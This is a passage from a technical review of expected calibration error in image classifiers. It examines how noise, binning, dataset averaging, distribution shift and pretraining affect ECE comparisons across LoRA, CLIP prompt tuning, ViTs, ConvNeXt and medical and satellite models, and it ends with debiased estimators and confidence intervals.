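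Chance can also make bins look underconfident. In a perfectly calibrated model with this accuracy, such bins could contribute up to about 0.14 points on average, so chance could explain LoRA's minimum of 0.06, but BaLoRA's 0.24 is harder to explain that way. Because these are only minimums, they don't establish that BaLoRA is more underconfident than LoRA. They do mean that on Flowers, discouraging overconfidence addresses at most part of the problem and could make the rest worse. The signed gap for each dataset would show whether BaLoRA had lowered confidence where it was too high.

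### LoRA ensembles and repeated runs

*EulerLoRA* (Anumasa and Liu, 2026) does report repeated runs, and some of its gaps are much larger. It compares several ways of getting multiple predictions from LoRA on a ViT-B/32. LoRA-Ensemble trains several corrections, called adapters, on one frozen model and averages their predictions. EulerLoRA trains fewer adapters and varies them at random. A rank-20 adapter is a sum of 20 simple parts, and EulerLoRA samples which parts to use, scaling them so that the average correction matches ordinary LoRA's. At test time, it can average the predictions from several samples or use all the parts at once.

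These are the results on CIFAR-100. The spread is one standard deviation over repeated runs, five of them for EulerLoRA.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Multi-class Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ViT without LoRA | 76.6% | 14.5 ± 0.4% | 1.181 | 0.370 |
| LoRA | 79.6% | 1.4 ± 0.3% | 0.671 | 0.286 |
| LoRA-Ensemble, 16 adapters | 82.5% | 3.5 ± 0.1% | 0.587 | 0.253 |
| EulerLoRA, 2 adapters, random samples | 82.6% | 5.8 ± 0.2% | 0.589 | 0.253 |
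| EulerLoRA, 2 adapters, all parts | 82.6% | 1.3 ± 0.2% | 0.559 | 0.244 |

Neither the choice of seed nor the size of the test set could explain the 13-point gap between the ViT without LoRA and the one with it. But the single LoRA model also has a lower ECE than the 16-adapter ensemble, even though the ensemble is better on accuracy, log loss and Brier score. Choosing between those two by ECE would mean picking the model that makes about 290 more mistakes on the 10,000 test images.

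Averaging predictions tends to lower confidence and usually raises accuracy. For any image, the highest probability in the average cannot exceed the average of the members' highest probabilities, and it is lower whenever they disagree on the top class. Lower confidence and higher accuracy help if the members are overconfident, but they can make well-calibrated members underconfident as a group. That would explain why random sampling raised EulerLoRA's ECE from 1.3% to 5.8% on CIFAR-100 but lowered it from 4.0% to 2.1% on the skin lesions of HAM10000. On each dataset, both figures come from the same trained models. An ECE for a method like BaLoRA or EulerLoRA is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states how the model made its predictions.

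The HAM10000 test set has about 2,000 images, a fifth of the data. With 15 bins and 89% accuracy, the noise floor could be as high as 2.2%, so EulerLoRA's 2.1% may be the lowest ECE to expect on this test set. The difference between LoRA-Ensemble's 3.7% and the 4.0% of EulerLoRA without sampling is about one run-to-run standard deviation.

When every run uses the same test images, as on CIFAR, that standard deviation reflects randomness in training but not in the selection of test images. An ECE of 1.4 ± 0.3% could change by more than 0.3 points on a new set of test images.

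Anumasa and Liu took most of their baselines from the paper that introduced LoRA-Ensemble but trained some themselves. On CIFAR-10, single-adapter LoRA had an ECE of 0.9% in the earlier paper and 2.2% in theirs. The accuracies were almost the same, at 94.5% and 94.66%, and the standard deviation of ECE between runs was 0.1 points in both cases. The rank or other settings may have differed. The 1.3-point gap is 13 times the largest ECE gap among Coscia and colleagues' three methods on the same dataset, so it is risky to compare a new method with an ECE copied from another paper.

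### Prompt tuning of CLIP

Some of the largest ECE gaps between fine-tuning methods appear in prompt tuning of CLIP. CLIP, here with a ViT-B/16 image encoder, classifies a photograph by comparing the image's features with a text encoder's features for sentences such as "a photo of a beagle". CoOp, a prompt-tuning method, replaces the words before the class name with learned vectors and leaves both encoders unchanged. Any class name can follow these vectors, so the tuned model can also be tested on classes not used in tuning.

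*M-PFT*, from October 2026, compares nine such methods on ten datasets. Each method was trained on 16 images per class from about half of a dataset's classes, then tested separately on those classes and on the remaining "new" ones. On the new classes, CLIP without tuning averaged 74.92% accuracy and 4.65% ECE. CoOp averaged 69.25% and 12.63%. KgCoOp, which keeps the learned prompt's text features close to those of a hand-written prompt, averaged 74.07% and 3.90%.

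These averages cover three training runs. MMRL is the only method with a published spread. Its ECE on new classes had a standard deviation between runs of 0.47 points on average and 2.08 points on aircraft, the least stable dataset. The gap between CoOp and KgCoOp is much larger, at 8.7 points on average and 24 on aircraft. CoOp's average ECE on new classes was also above 9% when CLIP used a ResNet-50 or a ViT-B/32 as its image encoder, so its high ECE isn't limited to one model.

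Part of CoOp's high ECE comes from its lower accuracy. Tuning reduced its accuracy on the new classes by 5.7 points, which would raise the signed gap by the same amount even if its confidence had stayed the same.

M-PFT adds two penalties to training. One pushes the text features of different classes apart, and the other keeps each class's features close to where they were before tuning. With them, CoOp's average ECE on new classes fell from 12.63% to 4.75%, and its accuracy rose to 72.68%.

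*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues, 2026) reports an average ECE of 12.45% for CoOp on new classes. Its figures for the ten datasets it shares with *M-PFT* are identical to two decimal places, so they do not appear to be independent confirmation. The averages differ only because the 2026 paper also includes ImageNet.

Their test of temperature scaling also doesn't isolate its effect on ECE. On new classes, CoOp's average ECE was 12.45% without temperature scaling and 9.45% with it. On the classes used for training, it was 6.35% without and 2.96% with. But temperature scaling cannot change which class a model predicts, and the accuracies differ too. For example, CoOp's accuracy on the training classes of Flowers was 90.00% in one case and 97.72% in the other. The two sets of results must therefore come from different predictions.

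The wording of a prompt can also change ECE without any training. *A-TPT* (Ahamed, Miriya Thanthrige and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 hand-written prompts on CLIP with a ResNet-50. On the object photographs of Caltech101, ECE was 5.66% with "a" before the class name and 10.84% with "the nearest shape in this image is", while accuracy fell only from 83.2% to 80.1%. A fair comparison of prompt-tuning methods should therefore start them all from the same prompt.

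### What an average over datasets hides

CoOp's average of 12.63% on new classes combines ten very different results:

| Dataset | New classes | Accuracy | ECE | ECE ÷ error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 50 | 24.79% | 30.44% | 0.40 |
| DTD (textures) | 23 | 52.98% | 20.82% | 0.44 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 50 | 62.83% | 18.74% | 0.50 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 198 | 70.77% | 13.70% | 0.47 |
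| Flowers | 51 | 69.90% | 12.13% | 0.40 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 5 | 64.68% | 11.88% | 0.34 |
| Stanford Cars | 98 | 65.29% | 11.73% | 0.34 |
| Food101 | 50 | 90.57% | 3.03% | 0.32 |
| Caltech101 | 50 | 94.18% | 2.16% | 0.37 |
| Pets | 18 | 96.49% | 1.67% | 0.48 |

CoOp's ECE is 18 times as high on aircraft as on Pets, but slightly lower relative to its error rate. If the gaps between confidence and accuracy all reflect overconfidence, CoOp is overconfident to a similar degree across datasets relative to its error rate, and its ECE is high where it makes many mistakes. Difficult datasets therefore dominate the average ECE. A method could be badly overconfident in its mistakes on Pets and hardly affect the average, because even full confidence in every mistake would give an ECE of only about 3.5% there.

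The average also doesn't show the direction of the gaps. Both prompt-tuning papers describe tuned models as typically underconfident on the classes used for training and overconfident on new ones, and both support this with reliability diagrams. Pets doesn't fit this pattern well. On its new classes, six of the nine methods have an ECE above their error rate, so at least part of that ECE must come from underconfidence. KgCoOp, for example, has an error rate of 2.33% and an ECE of 3.42%. Chance could explain about half a point of underconfidence on a test set of this size, but probably not the whole difference.

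A correction aimed at overconfidence can increase ECE on such a dataset. On new classes, adding the M-PFT penalties to ProDA, another of the nine methods, lowered average ECE from 9.03% to 3.99% but raised ECE on Pets from 1.96% to 5.55%. Overconfidence can contribute no more to ECE than the error rate, which was 3.37% on Pets, so at least 2.2 points of the 5.55% came from underconfidence.

A small change in the average can come from a single dataset. With MMRL, the penalties lowered average ECE on new classes from 3.72% to 3.47%. The entire drop came from EuroSAT, where ECE fell from 8.96% to 6.34%. Average ECE over the other nine datasets rose slightly, from 3.13% to 3.15%. The drop on EuroSAT is larger than the spread between runs, which was about one point, but it was measured on five classes of satellite images.

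A plain average gives those five classes as much weight as the 198 new classes of SUN397. Suppose a method has an ECE of 1% on a dataset of 20,000 test images and 20% on one of 1,000. The plain average is 10.5% and the average weighted by number of images is 1.9%, so neither shows that the ECE reached 20% on one dataset. The plain average is suited to estimating how the method will do on a new task, while the weighted average describes the typical test image.

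Small test sets also add more upward bias to the average ECE. DTD's official test set has 40 images per class, so its 23 new classes have 920. At 54% accuracy and with 15 bins, the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model could be as high as 5% from sampling noise alone. KgCoOp's ECE on these classes was 4.38%, and 3.23% with the M-PFT penalties, so neither value is good evidence of miscalibration. Averaging over ten datasets reduces the random scatter in ECE but doesn't remove this bias.

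## What ECE has shown about pretrained image models

Guo and colleagues' 2017 results suggested that calibration gets worse as networks become more accurate. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues tested this with 180 models from 16 families, on ImageNet and many altered or newly collected versions of it. The models included ViTs, BiT, CLIP and MLP-Mixer, which consists only of simple fully connected networks.

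ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT models were more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017 and than AlexNet, the first convolutional network to win the ImageNet competition, so the expected decline in calibration did not appear. The families differed more clearly after temperature scaling, which removes a model's general over- or underconfidence. After scaling, ViTs had lower ECE than BiT models of the same accuracy, and BiT models had lower ECE than equally accurate SimCLR models, which are ResNets pretrained without labels. Within most families, the larger models had slightly higher ECE but made fewer mistakes.

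The amount of pretraining did not explain these differences. For a small BiT model, ECE after temperature scaling was 1.85% with 1.3 million pretraining images, 1.82% with 12.8 million and 1.85% with 300 million. For a larger one, it was 2.72%, 3.11% and 2.36%. Neither model size nor pretraining could account for the gap between families, so Minderer and colleagues suggested that architecture matters, particularly whether a network uses convolutions. But they measured ECE on ImageNet, which has more than a million training images. Pretraining could matter more for a task with only a few thousand training images.

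They also tested the models under distribution shift using ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with artificial damage, such as blur or compression artefacts, at five levels of severity. ECE generally rose with severity, but more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the other families, and more slowly for large models than for small ones.

### Newer models with too little confidence

Four years later, Hekler and colleagues found highly accurate models that were poorly calibrated because they were underconfident, unlike the overconfident networks of 2017. They compared six models on 45,000 ImageNet validation images. The older designs were ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and Swin, a transformer that processes images in small windows. The newer ones were ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with features borrowed from transformers, and BEiT and EVA, transformers pretrained by reconstructing hidden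 parts of images.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 81.8% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 86.2% | 9.4% | 1.6% |

ConvNeXt is more accurate than the ViT (86.2% against 81.8%) but has more than twice its ECE (9.4% against 3.8%). In the reliability diagrams, the newer models are underconfident, while the older ones tend to be overconfident. If each model's confidence were off in the same direction in every bin, mean confidence would be 86.2 − 9.4 = 76.8% for ConvNeXt and 81.8 + 3.8 = 85.6% for the ViT. ConvNeXt would then be almost 9 points less confident than the ViT despite being 4.4 points more accurate.

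Temperature scaling removes most of ConvNeXt's ECE because its confidences are too low almost everywhere, and a single temperature below 1 raises them all. After scaling, the two models' ECEs still differ by half a point, but this is weak evidence that ConvNeXt is better calibrated. The difference is only about twice the standard error expected from 45,000 images, and small ECEs after temperature scaling depend heavily on how the confidences are binned.

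Hekler and colleagues did not test what causes the underconfidence. They list architecture, pretraining data, and training techniques such as data augmentation and regularisation as possible causes. Label smoothing, a common form of regularisation, illustrates how a training technique could do it. In ordinary training, the target probability is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With $K$ classes and smoothing $\lambda$, the target becomes $1-\lambda+\lambda/K$ for the true class and $\lambda/K$ for each of the others. If the top class has a true probability of $q$, a model that learns these targets perfectly gives it a confidence of

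$$(1-\lambda)\,q + \frac{\lambda}{K}$$

This is lower than $q$ by $\lambda(q - 1/K)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, 1,000 classes and ConvNeXt's accuracy of 86.2%, the average shortfall would be 0.1 × (0.862 − 0.001), or 8.6 points. That is close to ConvNeXt's ECE, though it doesn't show that label smoothing caused it.

The ViT-B/16 in Chidambaram and Ge's mean-replacement experiment had 85.14% accuracy on ImageNet and an ECE of 9.42%, almost the same as ConvNeXt's. Two models with the same architecture, evaluated with a similar number of bins, can thus differ in ECE by more than 5 points. Training must account for much of that difference, so an ECE describes a particular set of trained weights, not the ViT architecture in general.

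Hekler and colleagues present their results as contradicting the 2021 study, but both can be right. The ViT is fairly well calibrated in both, and the 2021 comparison included none of the three newer models. After temperature scaling, the more accurate ConvNeXt is again at least as well calibrated as the ViT. The hope that newer models would be well calibrated without correction no longer holds.

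Six models are also too few to establish a trend. All three newer models were pretrained on the 22,000-class version of ImageNet before final training on the standard version. Among the older models, only the ViT had comparable pretraining, so comparing the generations partly compares amounts of pretraining.

### Why ECE can fall as images get worse

Hekler and colleagues measured ECE on ImageNet-C, using 19 kinds of corruption at five severities. As the corruption got worse, ECE rose for the older models, as in earlier studies, but fell for the newer ones, even though their accuracy also fell.

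This happens because distribution shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy. Both fall on damaged images, but accuracy falls faster. The hypothetical model in this table starts about as underconfident as ConvNeXt. In each row, confidence minus accuracy has the same sign in every bin, so ECE equals the difference between mean confidence and overall accuracy.

| Images | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Mean confidence after temperature scaling | ECE after temperature scaling |
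|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86% | 77% | 9% | 86% | 0% |
| Moderately corrupted | 70% | 66% | 4% | 77% | 7% |
| Severely corrupted | 50% | 50% | 0% | 62% | 12% |

Without temperature scaling, the fall in ECE happens in four steps:

1. On clean images, mean confidence is 9 points below accuracy.
2. Moderate corruption lowers accuracy by 16 points but confidence by only 11.
3. Confidence is now only 4 points too low, so ECE has fallen by more than half, although the model makes more than twice as many mistakes.
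4. With severe corruption, accuracy catches up with confidence and ECE reaches zero. If accuracy fell any further, the model would become overconfident and ECE would rise again.

Distribution shift makes models more overconfident. Each step of the shift therefore raises the ECE of a model that is already overconfident on clean images, but it can lower the ECE of a model that starts out underconfident. This explains both the rising ECE in the 2021 study and the falling ECE of the newer models.

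The last two columns show why temperature scaling can make calibration worse. The temperature comes from clean images, where raising the confidence is correct, but the same temperature also applies to damaged images, where the original confidence was nearly right. Suppose temperature scaling raises mean confidence by $\delta$, and the unscaled model is underconfident by $u$ on the damaged images. Scaling changes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy from $u$ to $|\delta - u|$, so it makes ECE worse whenever $u$ is less than half of $\delta$.

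Temperature scaling increased EVA's ECE by 1.8 points at severity 4 and by 3.4 points at severity 5. Three correction methods more flexible than temperature scaling also increased it at both severities.

Two other test sets contain real photographs instead of artificially damaged images. One of them, ImageNet-V2, has 10,000 new images collected by the original ImageNet procedure. ECE on ImageNet-V2 fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer models and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones. ConvNeXt's ECE therefore stayed at 5.7% or more. Temperature scaling still lowered it considerably, but raised EVA's ECE.

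ImageNet-A has 7,500 images, chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them, which biases the results against ResNet-50. The newer models had nearly the same ECE on it as on ordinary ImageNet, with ConvNeXt's falling slightly, while the older models became much more overconfident. Correction raised ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet-A, but the newer models as a group still had lower ECE than the older ones.

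Perez-Lebel and colleagues' results on ImageNet-R, a collection of images of paintings, toys and tattoos, fit the same pattern. A small ConvNeXt misclassified most of the ImageNet-R images, yet its calibration loss was lower than on ordinary ImageNet. A ViT-B/16's calibration loss was much higher on ImageNet-R.

So an engineer who monitors a model by its ECE could see the ECE improve while the model is failing. Accuracy and the signed gap would reveal the failure, but computing either requires labelled images from the new conditions.

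### Fine-tuning on medical images

Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT on four medical datasets to see whether these findings carry over to smaller tasks. They first trained only a new classification head, then the whole network, with smaller learning rates for the early layers. They chose the training settings by accuracy, not calibration.

The convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets. When Hekler and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption to the skin-lesion images, every model's ECE rose with its error rate. BEiT lost the least accuracy and its ECE rose the least, but ConvNeXt still had the highest accuracy and lowest ECE.

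The same ConvNeXt design behaved differently after fine-tuning on skin lesions than it had on ImageNet. Hekler and colleagues conclude that its ECE fell on ImageNet-C because of its training, particularly the extensive pretraining on similar images, and not its architecture. The difference could also arise if fine-tuning removes the model's initial underconfidence, so that corruption can only add to overconfidence.

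Test set size limits how much the comparison between architectures can show. Hekler and colleagues used the standard splits from MedMNIST, a collection of medical image datasets. The last column gives the highest possible noise floor for a model with 90% accuracy when ECE is computed with 15 bins.

| Dataset | Classes | Total images | Test images | Noise floor, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 2 | 780 | 156 | 7% |
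| Children's chest X-rays | 2 | over 5,500 | 624 | 4% |
| Retinal scans | 4 | 109,309 | 1,000 | 3% |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 7 | 10,015 | 2,005 | 2% |

The retinal dataset is by far the largest, but nearly all its images are in the training set. On the breast images, a difference of 2 or 3 points in ECE between two models could easily be due to chance.

The agreement across the four datasets is better evidence than any single result. If architecture made no difference, both convolutional networks would have lower ECE than both transformers about one time in six on a given dataset, and about one time in 1,300 on all four.

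But the convolutional networks were also more accurate, and that alone could lower their ECE. A more accurate model has fewer mistakes to be overconfident about, and its ECE estimate has less sampling bias. On 156 images, a perfectly calibrated model with 85% accuracy could have a noise floor about 1.4 points higher than one with 90%. The results support choosing a convolutional network for these four tasks under this fine-tuning procedure, but they don't show that a transformer's confidence would be less reliable at the same accuracy.

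Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks suit medical images because they pick up local texture and detail at several scales, but they did not test this explanation. A later comparison, *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Asare, Sagoe and Kissi, 2026), found almost no difference between a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on Kvasir, a set of 4,000 endoscopy images in eight classes. In five-fold cross-validation, which tests every image once, the ResNet had an accuracy of 92.12% and an ECE of 2.1%, and the ViT had an accuracy of 91.70% and an ECE of 2.3%.

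Asare and colleagues also used a single test set of 400 images, on which bin placement determined which of the two models had the lower ECE. With 15 bins and 92% accuracy, the noise floor on 400 images could be as high as 4.2%, more than either model's ECE in cross-validation. Their result shows that the advantage of convolutional networks doesn't hold for all medical images, though it doesn't refute the pattern across the four MedMNIST datasets.

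Recalibration also worked differently after fine-tuning. On ImageNet, isotonic regression and a method that fits smooth curves gave lower ECE than temperature scaling. On the medical datasets, temperature scaling and a close variant of it were the most reliable. The breast dataset has only 78 validation images to fit the correction, which favours a method with one parameter. The retinal dataset has more than 10,000, so a shortage of images cannot fully explain the result. All the methods helped less on the medical datasets than on ImageNet, except on the skin lesion dataset.

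### When pretraining improves calibration

*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) had earlier found that, compared with training from scratch, pretraining at least halved calibration error on every dataset tested, with the largest improvement on CIFAR-100. The paper used the root mean square version of calibration error with adaptive bins. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the pretrained network's error was 4.15%, and temperature scaling lowered it to 3.55%.

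This is compatible with the BiT results. The 2019 comparison was between models with and without pretraining, on fairly small datasets, while the BiT models differed in how much pretraining they had and were tested on ImageNet.

Mohta and Raffel (2021), in *The Impact of Domain Shift on the Calibration of Fine-Tuned Models*, found that pretraining improves calibration less when the pretraining and fine-tuning images come from different domains. This shift is present during fine-tuning, unlike the corruption in ImageNet-C, which appears only at test time. A ViT pretrained on photographs and fine-tuned on ultrasound images could therefore benefit less from pretraining than one fine-tuned on pet photographs, even if its test images closely resemble its fine-tuning images.

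A pretrained model's ECE on one dataset may therefore be a poor guide to its ECE on another. Tao and colleagues tested this by taking 11 vision transformers fine-tuned from ImageNet weights and ranking them by ECE on each dataset. The ranking on the reduced ImageNet, whose images are 16 pixels wide, had little relation to the rankings on the two CIFAR datasets.

With only eleven models, chance could hide a moderate relation. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, would have to be about 0.5 before chance became an unlikely explanation. The reduced ImageNet also has only 3,000 test images, so with 15 bins its noise floor could be as high as 2.8%, enough to reorder models with similar ECE. But Tao and colleagues found equally little agreement between datasets among convolutional networks, so it would be unwise to choose a pretrained ViT for a new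 task by its published ECE on ImageNet.

### Shifts between hospitals, cameras and styles

Artificial corruption may not resemble the changes models encounter in use. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested calibration on eight tasks with real shifts. In the medical tasks, the test images came from other scanners or hospitals, or from laboratories that stain tissue differently. In other tasks, the test set had other kinds of pictures instead of photographs, or wildlife camera images from new locations.

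They trained 420 models. For each task, they trained six architectures from scratch and fine-tuned four pretrained image encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2. For the four medical tasks, they also fine-tuned an encoder pretrained on biomedical images. They trained each architecture and encoder with each of five loss functions, which gives 240 models trained from scratch and 180 fine-tuned ones.

The fine-tuned models were better calibrated on average, both on familiar images and under distribution shift. A separate comparison of model sizes indicated that this was due to pretraining rather than the pretrained models' greater size. ECE was lower, but the advantage was clearest in the Brier score, which also improves when a model makes fewer mistakes.

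Some methods that lowered ECE under shift raised it on familiar images. One was to add unrelated pictures of textures to the images used to fit the temperature, about one for every ten. Among the fine-tuned models, this gave the best average of familiar and shifted ECE on six of the eight tasks. Another was to train with label smoothing and a penalty on overly certain predictions. Without later recalibration, this combination gave the lowest ECE under shift on six of the eight tasks, though it often raised ECE on familiar images.

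The buffer that protected ConvNeXt can explain this trade-off. Both methods discourage high confidence, which can make a model underconfident on familiar images but offsets some of its overconfidence under shift. Ensembles showed a similar effect. Roschewitz and colleagues averaged the predictions of three models, applying temperature scaling either to each model before averaging or to the average. Scaling each model first gave lower ECE under shift, while scaling the average generally gave lower ECE on familiar images. Averaging lowers confidence, and a temperature fitted afterwards on familiar images cancels that effect.

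Ranking these methods by ECE on familiar images alone would therefore give nearly the wrong order for someone who expects images from a new scanner or hospital. No setting is best for both familiar and unfamiliar images unless the model can distinguish between them.

In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) compared pretrained models as starting points for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 100 models on five datasets and tested each on a kind of image absent from the fine-tuning data. For PACS, a dataset with seven classes of objects, they fine-tuned models on cartoons, photographs and sketches, then tested them on artworks. Larger models and models with more pretraining data generally had lower ECE on these new kinds of image. ECE fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

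Accuracy improved at the same time, which makes the trend in ECE harder to interpret. On PACS, accuracy rose from 88.1% for a ResNet-50 with standard training to 96.7% for the best large ViT. The error rate, which caps the overconfident part of ECE, fell from 11.9% to 3.3%. On OfficeHome, which shows everyday objects in four styles, it fell from 37.3% to 12.6%. The larger models could be just as overconfident relative to their number of mistakes and still have a much lower ECE.

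Naganuma and colleagues advise comparing ECE mainly among accurate models. Their results are a good reason to start from a large pretrained model, which makes fewer mistakes in any case. One would have to compare each model's ECE with its error rate to find out whether the pretrained model's confidence also better reflects the mistakes it still makes.

### Satellite images under cloud

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, did a similar study on satellite and aerial images. They compared 16 image encoders: eight pretrained on such images, seven pretrained on everyday photographs, and one baseline with random filters. They froze each encoder's weights and trained only a linear head on four classification datasets. They also tested five datasets in which a model labels every pixel.

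On clean images, the satellite encoders averaged 84.7% accuracy and 3.4% ECE, and the general encoders averaged 83.9% and 3.8%. The random-filter baseline was much less accurate, at 73.9%, but its ECE was 3.9%, so comparing ECE alone would show almost no difference between it and the trained encoders.

The satellite and general encoders differed in calibration once artificial cloud was added to the images. At the third of five severity levels, average accuracy over all 16 encoders fell from 84% to 34%, and ECE rose to 40.0% for the satellite encoders and 24.1% for the general ones. At the highest severity, accuracy was 15%, and ECE ranged from 32% to 82%. Nearly all the models were overconfident. The satellite encoders had the higher average ECE at every severity of cloud, sensor noise and motion blur.

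Lehmann and colleagues found that the features of satellite encoders changed less when the images got worse, and suggest that this left the head with less information with which to lower its confidence. But the evidence is a correlation among 15 encoders and doesn't establish the cause. The two groups also differ in architecture, size and training methods, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, had stable features without being especially overconfident.

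Cloud also changed the ranking of the encoders. Between clean images and the third level of cloud, Kendall's rank correlation was 0.39 for accuracy but only 0.07 for ECE, so the ECE ranking under cloud had little relation to the ranking on clean images. The ECE ranking was fairly stable between the third and fifth levels of cloud, with a correlation of 0.72.

Noise in the clean measurements probably explains part of this. Three of the four classification test sets have about 1,000 images. With 15 bins and 85% accuracy, the noise floor on a set that size could be as high as 3.5%, about the same as the encoders' clean ECE. A ranking based on values this similar and noisy would not predict anything well, even if some encoders really were better calibrated on clean images. Under heavy cloud, the encoders' ECEs differ by tens of points, far more than chance could produce.

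Temperature scaling did not help. Lehmann and colleagues fitted the temperature on 400 clean images, where confidence was already close to accuracy, so there was little to correct. At the third level of cloud, average ECE rose from 40.0% to 40.3% for the satellite encoders and from 24.1% to 25.1% for the general ones. Replacing the linear head with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that represents its own uncertainty, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled ECE on clean images, from 3.6% to 10.8%. The tests on hospitals and cameras showed the same trade-off.

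Users also could not avoid the errors by rejecting uncertain predictions. The excess AURC, which measures how far the confidence ranking is from perfect, rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at the third level of cloud. At the highest severity, rejecting the least confident 10% of predictions hardly improved accuracy on the rest.

The amount of training data affected calibration even without any shift. Lehmann and colleagues trained the heads on 1% of the available images and again on 75%. The correlation between the two rankings of encoders was 0.75 for accuracy but 0.28 for ECE, and calibration was worst with the least data. An encoder's calibration with plentiful labels therefore does not reliably predict its calibration on a task with few, where people most often rely on pretrained models. All of these results are for linear heads on fixed encoders, and fine-tuning all the weights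 could change both the features and the confidence.

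## Better estimates and what to report with them

Subtracting the noise floor from an ECE overcorrects, because the upward bias shrinks as the true gap grows. If the gaps are squared instead, the bias in each bin equals the variance of the measured gap, whatever the true gap is, so one can estimate that variance from the bin's images and subtract it.

### Subtracting the noise from squared gaps

Bröcker, and separately Ferro and Fricker, published corrections of this kind in 2012, and Kumar and colleagues later applied the idea to neural networks. *V-ECE* gives their version. For a bin with $n_m$ images, accuracy $a_m$ and mean confidence $\bar p_m$, it is

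$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\Big[(\bar p_m - a_m)^2 - \frac{a_m(1-a_m)}{n_m - 1}\Big]$$

The subtracted term estimates how much the bin's accuracy varies by chance. In the worked example of 1,000 images and five bins, the four occupied bins give these values:

| Bin | Images | Squared gap | Estimated noise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 50 | 0.00040 | 0.00429 | −0.00389 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.00490 | 0.00250 | 0.00240 |
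| 0.6 to 0.8 | 150 | 0.00810 | 0.00158 | 0.00652 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 700 | 0.00160 | 0.00009 | 0.00151 |

The differences, weighted by bin size, sum to 0.00208. The square root is 4.6%, compared with 5.3% without the correction. The negative value in the lowest bin has to stay in the sum, because negative values in some bins offset values that are too high by chance in others. If the whole sum is negative, the usual practice is to report zero.

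A slightly different version shows where the bias comes from. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, multiply the errors of different images in the same bin. As before, $d_i$ is the confidence on image $i$ minus its mark of 1 or 0. Their estimate is

$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{1}{n_m - 1}\sum_{\substack{i,j \in B_m \\ i \ne j}} d_i\, d_j$$

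For two independent images, the product $d_i d_j$ averages to the true squared gap, with no noise term. The ordinary estimate of the squared gap also pairs each image with itself, which adds $d_i^2$. That term is never negative, so it pushes the estimate up even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

The debiased estimator removes sampling bias but not binning bias. Gaps of opposite sign still cancel inside a bin, and the user still has to choose the number of bins. The estimator also works only for squared gaps, so its result isn't comparable with an ordinary ECE.

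### Adding bins until accuracy stops rising

Roelofs and colleagues proposed a way to choose the number of bins from the data, called the monotonic sweep:

1. Sort the test images by confidence and start with one bin.
2. Divide them into two equal-mass bins, then three, then four, and so on.
3. Each time, check that accuracy never falls from one bin to the next higher one.
4. At the first failure, go back to the previous number of bins and compute the calibration error with it.

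The sweep assumes that a model's true accuracy never falls as its confidence rises, so any fall in measured accuracy must be due to chance. Roelofs and colleagues argue that training by maximum likelihood should produce this pattern given unlimited data, and note that most recalibration methods make the same assumption.

If the assumption is wrong, the sweep can miss the error completely. In the earlier example of 200 images, half with confidence 0.88 and half with 0.92, accuracy falls from 0.96 to 0.84 between two equal-mass bins, so the sweep goes back to one bin and returns zero. If those accuracies are the true ones, the calibration error is 8%. The sweep can also stop early when a ViT is very accurate, because once some bins contain no errors, a single mistake at a higher confidence makes accuracy fall.

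To test whether the estimator matters in practice, Roelofs and colleagues used it to choose between three recalibration methods (histogram binning, isotonic regression and temperature scaling) for ten convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Choosing by the sweep gave the best method for seven networks. Choosing by ordinary ECE gave it for three, about as many as random guessing would.

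The evidence for the sweep is weaker than it looks from those numbers. The sweep made the right choice wherever ordinary ECE did, so the difference comes from four networks. If the two estimators were equally good, four disagreements would all favour the same one about one time in eight. Roelofs and colleagues also had to define "best" without knowing the true calibration error. They estimated it from smooth curves fitted to each network's results and considered only monotonic curves, so their reference shares the sweep's main assumption.

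In simulations based on the same ten networks, the sweep's average bias was about a third smaller than that of the debiased estimator with 15 equal-mass bins. For perfectly calibrated models, the debiased estimator was better. Those models need four bins or fewer, and the sweep tends to use more. The debiased estimator is therefore better after temperature scaling, when the remaining gaps are small, and the sweep is better for a model that is clearly overconfident. Roelofs and colleagues call choosing between the two "splitting hairs", since both improve on the usual equal-width ECE.

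### Confidence intervals

A single estimate doesn't show how far it could be from the truth. For a miscalibrated model, Sun and colleagues start from an ordinary 90% interval around their debiased estimate:

$$T \pm 1.64\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \mathbb{V}[g^2] + 4\,\mathbb{E}[g^2 v]$$

Here $g$ is the true gap at a given confidence, and $v$ is the variance of $d_i$ at that confidence. Both have to be estimated from the bins.

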